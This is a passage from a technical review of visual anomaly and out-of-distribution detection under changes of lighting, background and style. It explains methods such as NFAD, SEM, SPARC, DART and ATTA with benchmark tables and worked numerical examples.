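
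The test images contain real anomalies, but the style changes are simulated. Each image randomly stays unchanged, becomes 20%, 40% or 60% darker, or shrinks by 5%, 10% or 15% inside its frame. Efe and Temizel trained one version of their detector without brightness or size changes, so that the training data wouldn't contain the test shifts. The middle column of the table shows the average AUROC over the six altered conditions, each tested separately, and the last column shows the AUROC when all seven conditions are mixed.

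| Detector | Unchanged | Altered, tested separately | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efe and Temizel, without test shifts in training | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| Efe and Temizel, with test shifts in training | 94.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% |

CSAD and SALAD did best on unchanged images but lost about 30 points or more when the conditions were mixed. SALAD's loss came mainly from scores that changed with the lighting or size, so a separate threshold for each condition would help. CSAD mostly lost its ability to rank anomalies above normal images within a single condition, and new thresholds can't restore that.

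CSAD and SALAD also train on synthetic anomalies, so crafted outliers alone don't make a detector robust. Efe and Temizel suggest that the difference comes from how the score is computed. CSAD and SALAD still measure, at least in part, how far an image is from normal data, and darkness increases that distance. A classifier compares the evidence for a normal product with the evidence for a broken rule, and darkness may affect both equally. Mirzaei and colleagues' crafted outliers worked much less well with an ordinary teacher-student loss, which fits this explanation.

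The explanation is still unproven because the study's ablations don't separate the effect of the score from that of the large pretrained network, or test whether simpler anomalies would work as well. Training also included blur and noise, which may have helped with the other changes. The test doesn't simulate the uneven light and sensor noise that come with real darkness.

### When crafted outliers teach the wrong difference

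Saliency can fail to identify the core features of a texture such as woven cloth, because the pattern covers the whole image and no region is more important than the rest. Mirzaei and colleagues concede that their distortions may then amount to random changes. Some of these may resemble real defects, but others could look like ordinary variation in the weave, and labelling them OOD would cause false alarms.

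On images with a clear object, the most salient region may be in the background. A network that has learned to recognise ducks partly by the water around them may assign the water high saliency. Multiplying two saliency maps doesn't correct this, because the water remains important to the network's prediction when its colours change slightly. The method would then distort the water, leave the duck intact and label the image OOD, which would train the detector to respond to the background. In a brain scan, it could distort the skull instead of the tissue, because the map comes from a network trained on everyday photographs, which don't show where tumours appear.

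Replacing that network with each of six others changed the average AUROC after the shift by less than 2 points, so the choice among common pretrained networks matters little. But they could all make the same mistake, which a developer can check for by inspecting some of the crafted images before training.

Even when the distortion falls on the object, the result may not resemble the novelties that occur in use. A detector can separate intact landbirds from warped ones without learning how landbirds differ from waterbirds. This may be why Transformaly, which trains without crafted outliers, did better on Waterbirds. The detector could also learn to recognise the edges of the pasted region, which real novelties don't have.

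Mirzaei and colleagues tested their detector on random noise and photographs of house numbers, both very different from the crafted outliers, and its AUROC was at least 95.6%. These images are easy to detect because they differ from the training data in almost every respect, including style. An intact but unfamiliar object in the training style is harder to detect.

A list of possible anomalies has the same weakness. If a real product breaks a rule the language model didn't generate, Efe and Temizel's classifier has no class for the error and may give most of the probability to a normal class. They did not measure performance separately on anomalies outside the list, so the classifier could miss them and still have a high average.

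## Removing style from a trained detector's features or score

A developer can also subtract the effect of style from a trained detector's features or score, without changing how the detector is trained. This method doesn't require environment labels or crafted outliers, but it requires a way to tell how much of a high score comes from style.

### Subtracting the probability of the style

Yang and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, SEM, together with their full-spectrum benchmarks in 2022. They take features x from the last layers of a classifier, which mix content and style, and assume that the content part x_s and the style part x_n are independent:

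p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n)

Dividing p(x) by p(x_n) then leaves the probability of the content alone. With the sign reversed, so that a higher score means more likely OOD, SEM is

score = −log p(x_s) = log p(x_n) − log p(x)

The method represents x_n by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect the look of an image. It estimates each probability by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the training images.

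Suppose familiar content adds 2 to −log p(x) and new content adds 8, while photographic style adds 1 and sketch style adds 9. If bananas are familiar and laptops are new, a sketched banana has a −log p(x) of 11 and a photographed laptop has 9, so the banana looks more novel by density alone. After subtracting the style terms, the banana scores 2 and the laptop 8.

When content and style are not independent, p(x)/p(x_n) is the probability of the content given the style. If all the training bananas lie on kitchen tables and all the apples hang on trees, a banana on a tree would get a high novelty score, although both the fruit and the setting are familiar.

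A change of style must also shift both log densities by the same amount. Deep features are usually less sensitive to style than shallow ones, so replacing a photograph with a sketch might raise −log p(x) by only 3 but −log p(x_n) by 8. A sketched laptop would then score 8 + 1 + 3 − 9 = 3, barely more than a photographed banana.

On the DIGITS benchmark, SEM had an AUROC of 88.5% for near-OOD images, compared with 69.8% for the Mahalanobis distance and 31.6% for energy. On the everyday objects, SEM had 75.7%, compared with 72.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. On the chest X-rays, SEM reached 97.2%, but the near-OOD images were CT scans and X-rays of bones, not chest X-rays showing a new disease.

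The subtraction contributes little to the near-OOD result on DIGITS, because the density of the deep features alone scored 87.3%. For far-OOD images, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%, but the style statistics alone scored 72.6%.

The subtraction could worsen detection when the test contained no style-shifted ID images. SEM separated textures from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 77.3%, while four older scores exceeded 99%. The textures differ from digits in style as well as content, so SEM probably removed useful evidence.

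### Aero-engine blades in new conditions

More recent methods correct the features themselves. Several are designed for factory inspection, and their main test is AeBAD-S, a benchmark introduced in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). It contains photographs of single aero-engine blades, some from real engines and some full-size replicas. Inspectors view such blades through a borehole, so the angle and light vary with the hole's position.

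The training set has 521 photographs of undamaged blades. The 1,639 test photographs form four groups. One group matches the training conditions, and the other three have new backgrounds, lighting or viewpoints. Each group contains both normal and damaged blades, so style shift affects ID and OOD images alike. Zhang and colleagues compute the AUROC within each group and average the results.

| Detector | Training conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
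|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | 85.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% |
| Deng and Li | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| NSA | 66.5% | 48.8% | 55.5% | 55.9% |

MMR is the researchers' own teacher-student detector. During training, its student receives only 60% of each image and learns to predict the teacher's features for the whole image. NSA learns from synthetic defects. Because the blades vary in position and size, many of these defects landed on the background, which made them too easy to recognise.

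New backgrounds and lighting hardly affected the first three detectors, but new viewpoints lowered their AUROC by 6 to 15 points. None of the detectors exceeded 86% AUROC even in the training conditions. A high average on AeBAD-S therefore depends at least as much on finding blade defects in general as on handling changes in style.

### Finding the directions of style

NFAD (nuisance-filtered anomaly detection) is by Cao and colleagues, a different group from the one behind GNL. It starts with a teacher-student detector much like MMR. The teacher is DINOv3, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector of 768 numbers. The residual r of a patch is the teacher's vector minus the student's.

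To find out how style moves these vectors, the researchers alter normal training images in two ways. Photometric alterations change the brightness, contrast, colour temperature or shading. Background alterations fill the area around the object with a plain colour or noise. For each patch, they subtract the teacher's original vector from its vector for the altered image. Both versions show the same object, so the difference Δz mainly reflects the alteration. They then compute

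M = average of Δz Δzᵀ

The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the alterations move the features most. The researchers keep 16 directions for each kind of alteration and combine them into a matrix V with 32 perpendicular columns. They repeat this for each product and for four depths of the network. At test time, they remove the part of the residual that lies in these directions:

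r' = r − VVᵀr

The method applies the same projection to the teacher's and student's vectors and scores each patch as one minus the cosine similarity of the projected vectors. The image's score is the average of the highest 1% of values in the resulting map.

NFAD can remove a combination of features, while Stylist can only keep or delete whole features. NFAD also doesn't need images from a second environment.

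### When projection helps and when it erases the defect

Suppose each patch has only two features, and V is the direction (1, 0), in which a change of lamp moves them.

| Patch | r | Length of r | r' | Length of r' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal surface, new lamp | (4, 0) | 4.0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Scratch, old lamp | (1, 3) | 3.2 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Scratch, new lamp | (5, 3) | 5.8 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Burn mark, old lamp | (3, 0) | 3.0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

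Before the projection, the normal surface under the new lamp ranks above the scratch under the old one. Afterwards, the scratch ranks higher and gets the same score under both lamps. But the burn mark darkens the surface, which moves the features in the same direction as changing the lamp does, so the projection completely removes the mark's effect on them.

### How much defects and style overlap

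Cao and colleagues measured how common the second case is by calculating the share of a residual's energy, or squared length, that lies in V:

f = ‖VVᵀr‖² / ‖r‖²

In the example, f is 10% for the scratch under the old lamp and 100% for the burn mark. For a random set of 32 directions out of 768, the expected share is 32/768, or 4.2%. The table gives the averages for real images. In the last three rows, the residual is the difference between a patch and its nearest normal training patch, so it doesn't depend on a student network.

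| Images and network | Defective patches | Normal patches |
|---|---|---|
| AeBAD-S, DINOv3 | 42.0% | 42.1% |
| MVTec AD, DINOv3 | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| VisA, DINOv3 | 36.5% | 31.5% |
| MVTec AD, DINOv3, nearest patch | 48.2% | 43.7% |
| MVTec AD, DINOv2, nearest patch | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| MVTec AD, WideResNet-50, nearest patch | 18.5% | 18.5% |

With vision transformers, 37–48% of the energy of defect residuals lies in V, which is about the same share as for normal patches or slightly more. The share is smaller for WideResNet-50, a convolutional network, but still well above its chance level of 4.8%.

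Defective patches also contain ordinary style variation, which could account for the overlap. To cancel this variation, the researchers subtracted the average residual of normal patches from that of defective ones. An even larger share of the difference lay within V: 58% on AeBAD-S, 64% on MVTec AD and 49% on VisA. The direction of a residual therefore can't be used to tell whether a lighting change or a defect caused it.

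The comparison with 4.2% exaggerates how special V is, because deep features vary far more in some directions than in others. Many unrelated changes would therefore overlap with V more than with random directions. Detection on AeBAD-S was nearly as good when V was built from the directions in which features of unaltered images vary most (90.5%, compared with 91.0% for the original V). The comparison between defective and normal patches doesn't have this problem, and it is enough to show that projection also removes evidence of defects.

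### Why image-level detection still improves

Projection improves the ranking of images because some images contain more style variation than others. If it removed the same fraction of every residual, the ranking would stay the same.

Suppose the squared contributions of style and content add up. A defect contributes 10, of which 4 lie in V, and mild lighting adds 1 in V, for a total of 11. A normal surface under strong lighting has 9 in V and 4 outside it, for a total of 13, so it ranks above the defect. Projecting out V leaves 6 for the defect and 4 for the normal surface. The defect now ranks higher, even though it lost 40% of its own contribution, because the normal surface lost more.

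Measurements on AeBAD-S partly fit this explanation. The next table uses root-mean-square lengths from Cao and colleagues to compare the residuals of normal patches in each shifted group with those in the training conditions.

| Test group | Excess before projection | Excess after projection |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 23% | 10% |
| New lighting | 20% | 16% |
| New viewpoint | 10% | 10% |

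Projection removed more than half of the excess caused by new backgrounds, a little of the excess from new lighting and none from new viewpoints. The ratio of defective to normal residuals changed by about 5% or less in each group, so defects still stood out.

### Finding the defect within an image

Localisation is less tolerant of lost evidence, because a defect has to stand out from the patches around it. On MVTec AD and VisA, projection removes a slightly larger share of defective residuals than of normal ones, which makes defects fainter on the map. But a change of lighting usually affects most of the image, while a scratch affects only a few patches. For localisation, NFAD therefore removes mainly the directions that act across the whole image. It finds them from unaltered normal images by calculating, for each direction,

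ρ = variance of the image averages / variance over all patches

Suppose two images have four patches each. If the values along one direction are 2, 2, 2, 2 in the first image and 4, 4, 4, 4 in the second, all the variation is between images and ρ is 1. If they are 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6, 0, 0, 0, both images have the same average and ρ is 0. NFAD keeps the quarter of directions with the lowest ρ and removes the rest.

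NFAD also removes less of the component if the discrepancy between teacher and student is concentrated in a few patches, as it would be for a small defect. Its measure of spread is 1 if all patches have the same discrepancy and close to 0 if only one patch has any. If the median training image has a spread of 0.5 and the test image has 0.1, NFAD removes only a fifth of the component.

The measured benefit of this selectivity is small. On AeBAD-S, pixel-level AUROC was 93.6% without projection, 94.4% with full projection and 94.9% with selective projection. AUPRO, which measures how well the map covers each defect regardless of its size, was 90.6% with either kind of projection. On MVTec AD, selective projection lowered AUPRO from 92.5% to 92.1%.

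The conflict between the two tasks is clearer when the number of directions varies. Increasing the number from 8 to 32 for each kind of alteration raised image-level AUROC from 89.8% to 91.4% but lowered AUPRO from 91.1% to 90.0%.

### Results on shifted and unshifted benchmarks

Cao and colleagues compared NFAD with other detectors, including FiCo, the method in *Filter or Compensate*. FiCo extends GNL by adding a module after each block of the student. The modules learn to reproduce the style of altered training images, so that the student and teacher should match on style and differ only on defects. The table gives image-level AUROC. VisA and MVTec AD have no deliberate change of style.

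| Detector | AeBAD-S | VisA | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFAD | 91.0% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| NFAD without projection | 86.7% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| MMR | 84.6% | 95.1% | 98.4% |
| Deng and Li | 81.1% | 96.3% | 98.6% |
| Dinomaly | 80.3% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| FiCo | 75.7% | 88.9% | 97.7% |
| RAD | 74.8% | 97.5% | 99.6% |
| PatchCore | 68.5% | 94.6% | 99.1% |

NFAD leads FiCo by 15.3 points on AeBAD-S, but 11 of those points come from NFAD's underlying detector and only about 4 from the projection. FiCo also did worse in all three tests than the simpler detector it builds on, by Deng and Li. Training on synthetic corruptions apparently didn't prepare FiCo for the blade images in AeBAD-S.

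The researchers argue that the projection mainly removes the effects of new imaging conditions, because it adds more points on AeBAD-S than on the unshifted benchmarks. But detectors have much more room to improve on AeBAD-S. Measured as a share of the gap to 100%, the projection closed about a third of it on AeBAD-S and about two fifths on VisA and MVTec AD. (The paper's supplement gives 98.8% on uncorrupted VisA images both with and without projection, so the gain there is uncertain.)

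NFAD's AUROC on AeBAD-S was 90.6% in the training conditions, 95.6% with new backgrounds, 91.7% with new lighting and 86.0% with new viewpoints. The paper doesn't give these figures without projection, so it's unclear which groups benefited from it. On Real-IAD, a large benchmark with no shift, NFAD scored 91.5%, slightly below the best result of 92.0%.

A test with corrupted VisA images isolates the effect of the projection better. The alterations used to find V include brightness and contrast but not blur or noise. The table shows results for the strongest corruption tested.

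| Corruption | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Contrast | 71.0% | 75.6% |
| Blur, not modelled | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Noise, not modelled | 80.6% | 85.1% |

Projection helped more with noise than with brightness, so it doesn't only help with the kinds of change used to find V. But most of the drop in AUROC remains. Contrast changes lowered AUROC from 98.8% to 71.0%, and projection recovered less than 5 of the 28 lost points.

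The benefit also depends on the detector. Across eight teacher networks, the gain on AeBAD-S ranged from 0.3 to 20 points. DINOv2, which started at only 63.0%, gained the most. Adding the projection to existing detectors helped much less. Even with the best number of directions, Deng and Li's detector gained 1.8 points, PatchCore 1.5 and ReContrast 1.2. UniAD, which is trained on all products together, lost 4 points when the projection removed the largest number of directions.

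### Separating broad from local differences in one image

NFAD has to choose its alterations in advance. Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, instead looks for style in the pattern of residuals across each test image. The method compares each of the image's 256 patches with its nearest normal training patch, using DINOv2 features, and stacks the residuals as rows of a matrix R. It then approximates R by the sum of two matrices, L and S, by minimising

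½‖R − L − S‖² + 10‖L‖_* + 8 Σ‖S_i‖

The second term is the sum of L's singular values, which is small if the patches change in a few shared directions. The last term adds up the lengths of S's rows, which favours an S with only a few active patches. L is meant to absorb broad changes such as lighting, while S keeps small defects. The OOD score is the average length of the five longest rows of S.

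Suppose new lighting adds the same vector of length 2 to every patch. L absorbs most of it, and the remainder is too small to enter S, so the lighting adds nothing to the score. A defect that gives one patch a residual of length 15 stays in S, although the penalty shrinks it to 7. But if a larger defect gives 25 patches the same residual of length 15, L absorbs 13 of the 15 in each patch and S is zero, so the defect adds nothing to the score.

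On AeBAD-S, scoring by S instead of R raised AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9%, a gain of 5.1 points (95% interval 2.4 to 8.1). Muhamath pooled all four test groups, so these figures aren't directly comparable with NFAD's average. The pooled test is harder in one respect because it compares normal blades in new conditions with damaged blades in old ones.

AUROC rose by 10 to 13 points for three types of damage but fell from 88.9% to 78.0% for "breakdown", which is damage from objects striking the blade. On four MVTec AD products not used to choose the settings, average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.3% on clean images and from 98.8% to 89.3% when normal images had added noise. A weighted sum of the lengths in S and L reduced these losses, reaching 97.4% on clean images, but its AUROC on AeBAD-S was only 70.8%.

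According to Muhamath, L and S don't simply correspond to style and defects. On bottles, the product used for development, capturing 90% of the residual energy took an average of 48 singular components for noisy normal images and 43 for defective ones. The defects were therefore at least as concentrated in a few directions as the style change. NFAD also found that direction doesn't separate defects from style changes. ShiftSplit-AD also relies on how widely a difference spreads, but it removes broad differences even when no shift has occurred.

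### Using a few normal images from the new conditions

A factory may be able to photograph a few good parts under its new lighting before inspection starts. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, use up to eight such images to find the directions to remove. At each position in the image, they calculate the average feature vector μ of the eight images and the directions in which the images differ from it. There are at most seven such directions, because the eight deviations add up to zero. With V now holding these directions, the corrected vector is

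f' = f − VVᵀ(f − μ)

For detectors that compare images with stored normal examples, the same correction applies to the stored examples. The table shows AUROC before and after the correction for three such detectors. MVTec AD 2 contains eight kinds of product, and some of its test images were taken under lighting absent from training.

| Detector | MVTec AD 2 | AeBAD-S | VisA, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
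| PatchCore | 68.7 → 83.6% | 64.1 → 66.3% | 94.3 → 93.9% |
| AnomalyDINO | 71.7 → 82.0% | 71.7 → 73.5% | 95.3 → 93.7% |
| SubspaceAD | 70.9 → 85.8% | 73.6 → 88.1% | 98.1 → 98.2% |

On the two shifted benchmarks, SPARC raised the average AUROC of three detectors by 12.9 points, while two standard corrections given the same eight extra images changed it by between −0.5 and 1.8 points, so the gains don't come merely from having those images. But some test images showed the same physical scenes as the calibration images. When Han and colleagues removed those test images, the gains became smaller but remained positive for most detectors.

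SPARC requires objects to appear in roughly the same place in every image. This may explain why five of the six detectors that use stored examples gained 5.2 points or less on AeBAD-S, where the blades are not aligned. SPARC can also treat harmless differences between good parts as style and remove directions that would reveal a defect.

### What form the shift must take

NFAD's correction would be exact if a change of style only added a vector within V to each patch's features. Small changes in brightness may come close to this. But a new lamp can also create glare on polished metal, which moves the features of a few patches in directions that the alterations never produced. A new viewpoint shows different surfaces of the object, so part of the change is in visible content. If an image is too dark to record a scratch, correcting its features cannot recover the scratch.

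Adding directions to V to cover more kinds of style also removes more of the defect energy. On AeBAD-S, V contains 42% of that energy with 32 directions and 58.5% with 64. A projection broad enough to cover every lamp, camera and background could remove most of the evidence of a defect.

ShiftSplit-AD doesn't require the direction of the shift to be known, but it assumes that style affects many patches in a similar way and that defects affect few. So glare would tend to stay in S and cause a false alarm, and corrosion over half a part could end up in L and be missed. SPARC can remove only variation that appears among its calibration images. If a new lamp moves all eight of them by the same amount in a direction in which they don't otherwise differ, the correction doesn't remove that change.

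The industrial tests also involve much milder changes than going from photographs to sketches. A pencil drawing changes the edges and texture of the object itself, and NFAD's changes to brightness and background don't reproduce that.

A developer with normal images from the new conditions can partly check NFAD's assumption by comparing those images' residuals with the residuals of held-out images from the training conditions. If the new residuals are larger and projection brings them back to a similar size, most of the shift lies within V. On AeBAD-S, this check would have supported the assumption for new backgrounds and counted against it for new viewpoints. The check can't show how much of an unseen defect the projection would remove.

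## Adapting the detector to the stream of test inputs

The inputs a detector receives in use contain information about the new conditions, even without labels. Test-time adaptation uses these inputs to adjust the detector as they arrive. SPARC, by contrast, needs a few images known to be normal, and GNL's test-time step pulls each input towards the training style without changing the detector.

An unlabelled stream can show whether its inputs form separate groups. Suppose fog moves photographs of fruit and laptops so far from the training images that a detector flags them all. If the fog moves both kinds in roughly the same way, they still form two clusters, and the detector can look for the gap between them. But the clusters don't show which one is fruit, so the detector has to get that information from another source.

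To check whether the clusters stay apart, Lee and colleagues averaged the features of all ID images and of all OOD images in a test. They found that an image's position along the line between the two averages separated ID from OOD well, with or without corruption. They also proved that if the averages are a distance D apart and neither group's variance along the line exceeds σ², at most 4σ²/D² of either group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. With D = 10 and σ = 1, that is at most 4%. The bound assumes the averages are known, but a deployed detector has to estimate them without labels.

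### How DART follows the two groups

DART, a method by Lee and colleagues, estimates the averages from batches of test images. It keeps two prototypes, one for in-distribution (ID) inputs and one for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, at each of several layers of a classifier with fixed weights.

DART has no prototypes when the first batch arrives, so it uses softmax confidence to divide the batch into provisional ID and OOD groups. Otsu's method chooses the threshold that makes the confidence scores within each group as similar as possible. DART then uses each group's average feature vector as that group's prototype.

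For later batches, DART measures an image's distance to the ID prototype, d_ID, and to the OOD prototype, d_OOD. With the sign set so that a higher score means more likely OOD, the score is

score = d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD)

Suppose that in clear weather the ID prototype is at (0, 0) and the OOD prototype is at (3, 0), and that fog adds 4 to the second feature of every image.

| Image | Features | d_ID | d_OOD | Score |
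|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit in fog | (0, 4) | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Laptop in fog | (3, 4) | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |

The scores are close together but in the right order, so Otsu's method puts the fruit in the ID group and the laptops in the OOD group. DART then removes outliers from each group. If the middle half of the distances to a prototype lie between 4 and 6, it ignores images further away than 6 + 1.5 × (6 − 4) = 9.

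The new prototype is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the current group's average. The ID prototype moves to (0, 0.8) and the OOD prototype to (3, 0.8). After ten such batches, both have moved about 90% of the way to the foggy images. The fruit then scores 0.12 and the laptops 0.88. The final score is the average of the scores from the chosen layers of the network, because different corruptions damage different layers.

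The update can also go wrong. If the fog adds 3 to the first feature instead, the fruit moves to (3, 0), where the OOD prototype is, and scores 1. The laptops move to (6, 0) and score 0.67. DART then labels the fruit OOD and the laptops ID, and further updates reinforce the mistake.

Every tenth batch, DART therefore checks whether the prototypes have been swapped. It averages the features of the images that the classifier is most confident about and uses this average as a reference point for ID. It swaps the prototypes back if the ID prototype is more than twice as far from this point as the OOD prototype and also points in a less similar direction.

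### Results when half the stream is new

The main tests apply ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity to both ID and OOD images. Each stream has one kind of corruption, one OOD dataset, and 100 batches of 100 ID and 100 OOD images each. The table shows AUROC with ImageNet as the ID dataset. OODD, another method that adapts during testing, updates only its stored OOD features.

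| Detector | Textures, corrupted | Plants and animals, corrupted | ImageNet-O, corrupted | Average of five OOD sets, corrupted | Average, uncorrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 99.4% | 93.2% | 66.6% | 89.1% | 96.1% |
| ODIN | 83.9% | 88.0% | 59.9% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| GradNorm | 84.1% | 85.5% | 58.3% | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| OODD | 80.2% | 85.8% | 65.8% | 73.7% | 86.9% |
| Softmax confidence | 72.9% | 82.3% | 62.2% | 72.8% | 86.9% |
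| Nearest-neighbour distance | 50.4% | 24.1% | 53.7% | 37.8% | 75.9% |

DART's largest lead is on textures, where it beats GradNorm by 15.32 points. Its average lead over ODIN is 9 points. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to be similar to ImageNet in visual complexity, it beats OODD by less than one point. When the smaller CIFAR-100 images are the familiar content, OODD has the better average AUROC under corruption, 83.6% against DART's 77.7%.

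Detection by nearest-neighbour distance fell well below chance, so corruption often left familiar images further from the training set than new images were. The shift therefore varied between images, but familiar and new images remained far enough apart for DART to separate them.

The groups may still be easier to find in these tests than in practice. As on other benchmarks, the detector could partly be telling two image collections apart, especially since DART's score includes early layers. That cue would be missing if the same camera photographed both new and familiar objects. New content may also be more varied in practice. When Lee and colleagues mixed two OOD datasets in each batch, AUROC stayed above 91%, but it fell to 68.1% when they mixed all five.

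The AUROC reported for DART is an average of the values calculated within each batch. It therefore doesn't compare images from different batches or measure how many errors DART makes at the thresholds it sets automatically.

DART's performance also depends on the score it starts from. With ResNet-50, DART's average AUROC under corruption was 88.0% when it started from softmax confidence, 84.4% from energy and 93.8% from ODIN. All three scores need a classifier, so a novelty detector trained without labels would have to start from some other score, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

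### When new content is rare or absent

Few deployed systems receive a stream in which half the inputs are OOD. Lee and colleagues varied the proportion of OOD inputs, using ImageNet as ID and photographs of plants and animals as OOD. In a second version of the test, DART first received five balanced batches and then updated its prototypes more slowly, keeping 95% of the old value at each update.

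| ID share of each batch | AUROC, usual start | AUROC after five balanced batches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5% | not reported |
| 80% | 93.9% | not reported |
| 90% | 70.3% | 96.2% |
| 95% | not reported | 95.3% |
| 99% | not reported | 89.2% |

The fall at 90% familiar images probably comes from poor prototypes. At that level, a batch of 200 contains 180 familiar images and 20 new ones. If the classifier is unsure about a quarter of the familiar images, 45 of them join the 20 new ones in the provisional OOD group, so the OOD prototype mostly represents difficult familiar images.

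The balanced start largely solves this problem, but it is hard to arrange. Five balanced batches of the usual size contain 500 OOD images. If 1% of inputs are new, it would take about 50,000 inputs to get that many, and someone would have to identify them to balance the batches. A developer who had 500 examples of the new content could instead train a classifier to recognise it.

Lee and colleagues report no test in which the stream contains only familiar content, which is the most important case for a factory that goes days without a defect. Otsu's method divides every batch into two groups, even when all the content is familiar. In a stream of familiar fruit, the OOD prototype could drift towards the bananas, and DART would start flagging them as OOD.

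DART can also fail when corruption affects familiar and new content unequally. When ID images were corrupted at the highest severity and OOD images at a lower one, AUROC fell to between 0.3% and 0.4%, meaning that DART ranked nearly every ID-OOD pair in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues suspect that the classifier was more confident about the less corrupted OOD images, which stopped the check from correcting the swapped prototypes. They consider such unequal corruption unlikely when both kinds of object share the same surroundings. That is reasonable for fog over a whole street, but less so when one object is close to the camera and another is far away.

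Batches are a further requirement. When uncorrupted images arrived one at a time after a balanced start of 20 images, AUROC on the Places scenes was 68.7%, compared with 96.3% in batches of 200. (The one-at-a-time figure compares images across the whole stream, which may explain part of the difference.)

### Learning to accept real novelties

A detector that adapts to every input can start to treat new content as normal. Suppose a detector in a factory scores each part by how far its measurement is from the average of recent parts. Good parts measure 0 and damaged ones 3. If 10% of parts are damaged, the average settles at 0.3, so good parts score 0.3 and damaged ones 2.7. But if a worn drill damages 80% of parts, the average moves to 2.4, so good parts score 2.4 and damaged ones only 0.6.

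The stream alone can't show whether normal parts now look different or most parts are damaged. A new lamp that changed the appearance of 80% of parts could produce the same numbers as damage to 80% of parts. Any method that adapts without labels has to make an assumption about which explanation is right.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that many adaptation methods were designed for classifiers and assume that new content never appears. Tent, for example, adjusts a network to make its class predictions more confident. If the network gives a foggy car 60% for "car", pushing that towards 90% probably helps. Raising the network's confidence on an unknown animal makes it look more like a known class and lowers its OOD score.

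### Adapting to one road scene at a time

In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) use two stages to adapt a road-scene segmentation network to one image at a time, while trying to keep unknown objects separate.

The first stage adjusts batch normalisation, the layers that rescale features using means and standard deviations recorded during training. ATTA compares these statistics with those of the test image and converts the difference into a probability p that the image comes from new conditions. It then uses

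new mean = p × image mean + (1 − p) × training mean

and mixes the variances in the same way. If the training mean is 10 and the image mean is 20, the new mean is 18 for p = 0.8 and 11 for p = 0.1. An image in familiar conditions therefore changes the network very little.

The second stage trains the network on its own most confident decisions. The OOD scores of the pixels often have two peaks, one for known content and one for unknown objects. ATTA fits a normal distribution to each peak and finds the score a at which the two are equally likely. With b as the standard deviation of all the scores, a pixel with score G has an estimated probability of being unknown of

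1 / (1 + exp(−(G − a)/b))

If a is 5 and b is 2, pixels with scores of 3, 5 and 8 have probabilities of 27%, 50% and 82% of being unknown. ATTA treats pixels below 30% as known and those above 60% as unknown, and ignores the rest. One training step then makes the network more confident about the classes of the known pixels and raises the probability it gives the others of being unknown. Unknown pixels get more weight because there are usually few of them. ATTA restores the original network before the next image.

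The table shows results with PEBAL, one of the detectors in the earlier road-scene tests. As in those tests, a good detector has high average precision (AP) and low FPR95. Road Anomaly's photographs show varied conditions, while LostAndFound's closely resemble the Cityscapes training images. "Image normalisation" replaces the training statistics entirely with those of the test image.

| Method | Road Anomaly, AP | Road Anomaly, FPR95 | LostAndFound, AP | LostAndFound, FPR95 |
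|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL without adaptation | 45.1% | 44.6% | 58.8% | 4.8% |
| Image normalisation | 47.8% | 59.4% | 35.0% | 29.4% |
| Tent | 47.5% | 60.0% | 35.3% | 29.5% |
| ATTA | 59.1% | 33.6% | 65.6% | 4.5% |

The two standard methods did the most harm on LostAndFound, where there was little shift to correct. Gao and colleagues attribute such losses to lower OOD scores for unknown objects. But Tent includes image normalisation, and its extra training step hardly changed the results, so most of the harm on these two datasets seems to come from estimating the statistics from a single image. Tent took only one step per image and was then reset, so it had little opportunity to learn the unknown objects.

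On scenes altered with fog, colour changes and blur, PEBAL's AUROC fell from 99.6% to 67.6%, and ATTA restored it to 99.2%. Image normalisation alone reached 99.0%. ATTA's advantage was clearer in average precision, at 87.1% against 82.0%, but the researchers had chosen ATTA's settings on this dataset.

The results on a public benchmark with hidden labels are stronger evidence. On its road-obstacle images, which vary in lighting, weather and road surface, ATTA raised PEBAL's average precision from 5.0% to 76.5%. ATTA helped weaker detectors less. For example, the energy score's FPR95 on LostAndFound worsened slightly, from 41.8% to 43.3%.

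ATTA shares DART's weakness of looking for two groups in every image. On an empty road, the higher-scoring group could consist of unusual but known pixels, and the training step could make the network flag them more strongly. The reset at least prevents that mistake from affecting later images. Adaptation also increased the processing time per image from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds on the graphics card used in the study.

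### Shifting normal data in tables

*When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tabular data, such as rows of medical measurements. Its method, RTTAD, trains an autoencoder to reconstruct normal rows from partly masked values and to predict the network's internal representation of the complete row. The OOD score is based on how badly the network performs.

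At test time, RTTAD selects only the rows it is most confident are normal or anomalous. It trains the network to reconstruct the apparently normal rows better and the apparently anomalous rows worse. It also moves the representation of each apparently normal row closer to its three nearest known normal rows, and moves the representations of apparent anomalies away. RTTAD then adds the rows it accepted as normal to the known normal set and repeats the process, so it needs a collection of test rows before it can give final scores.

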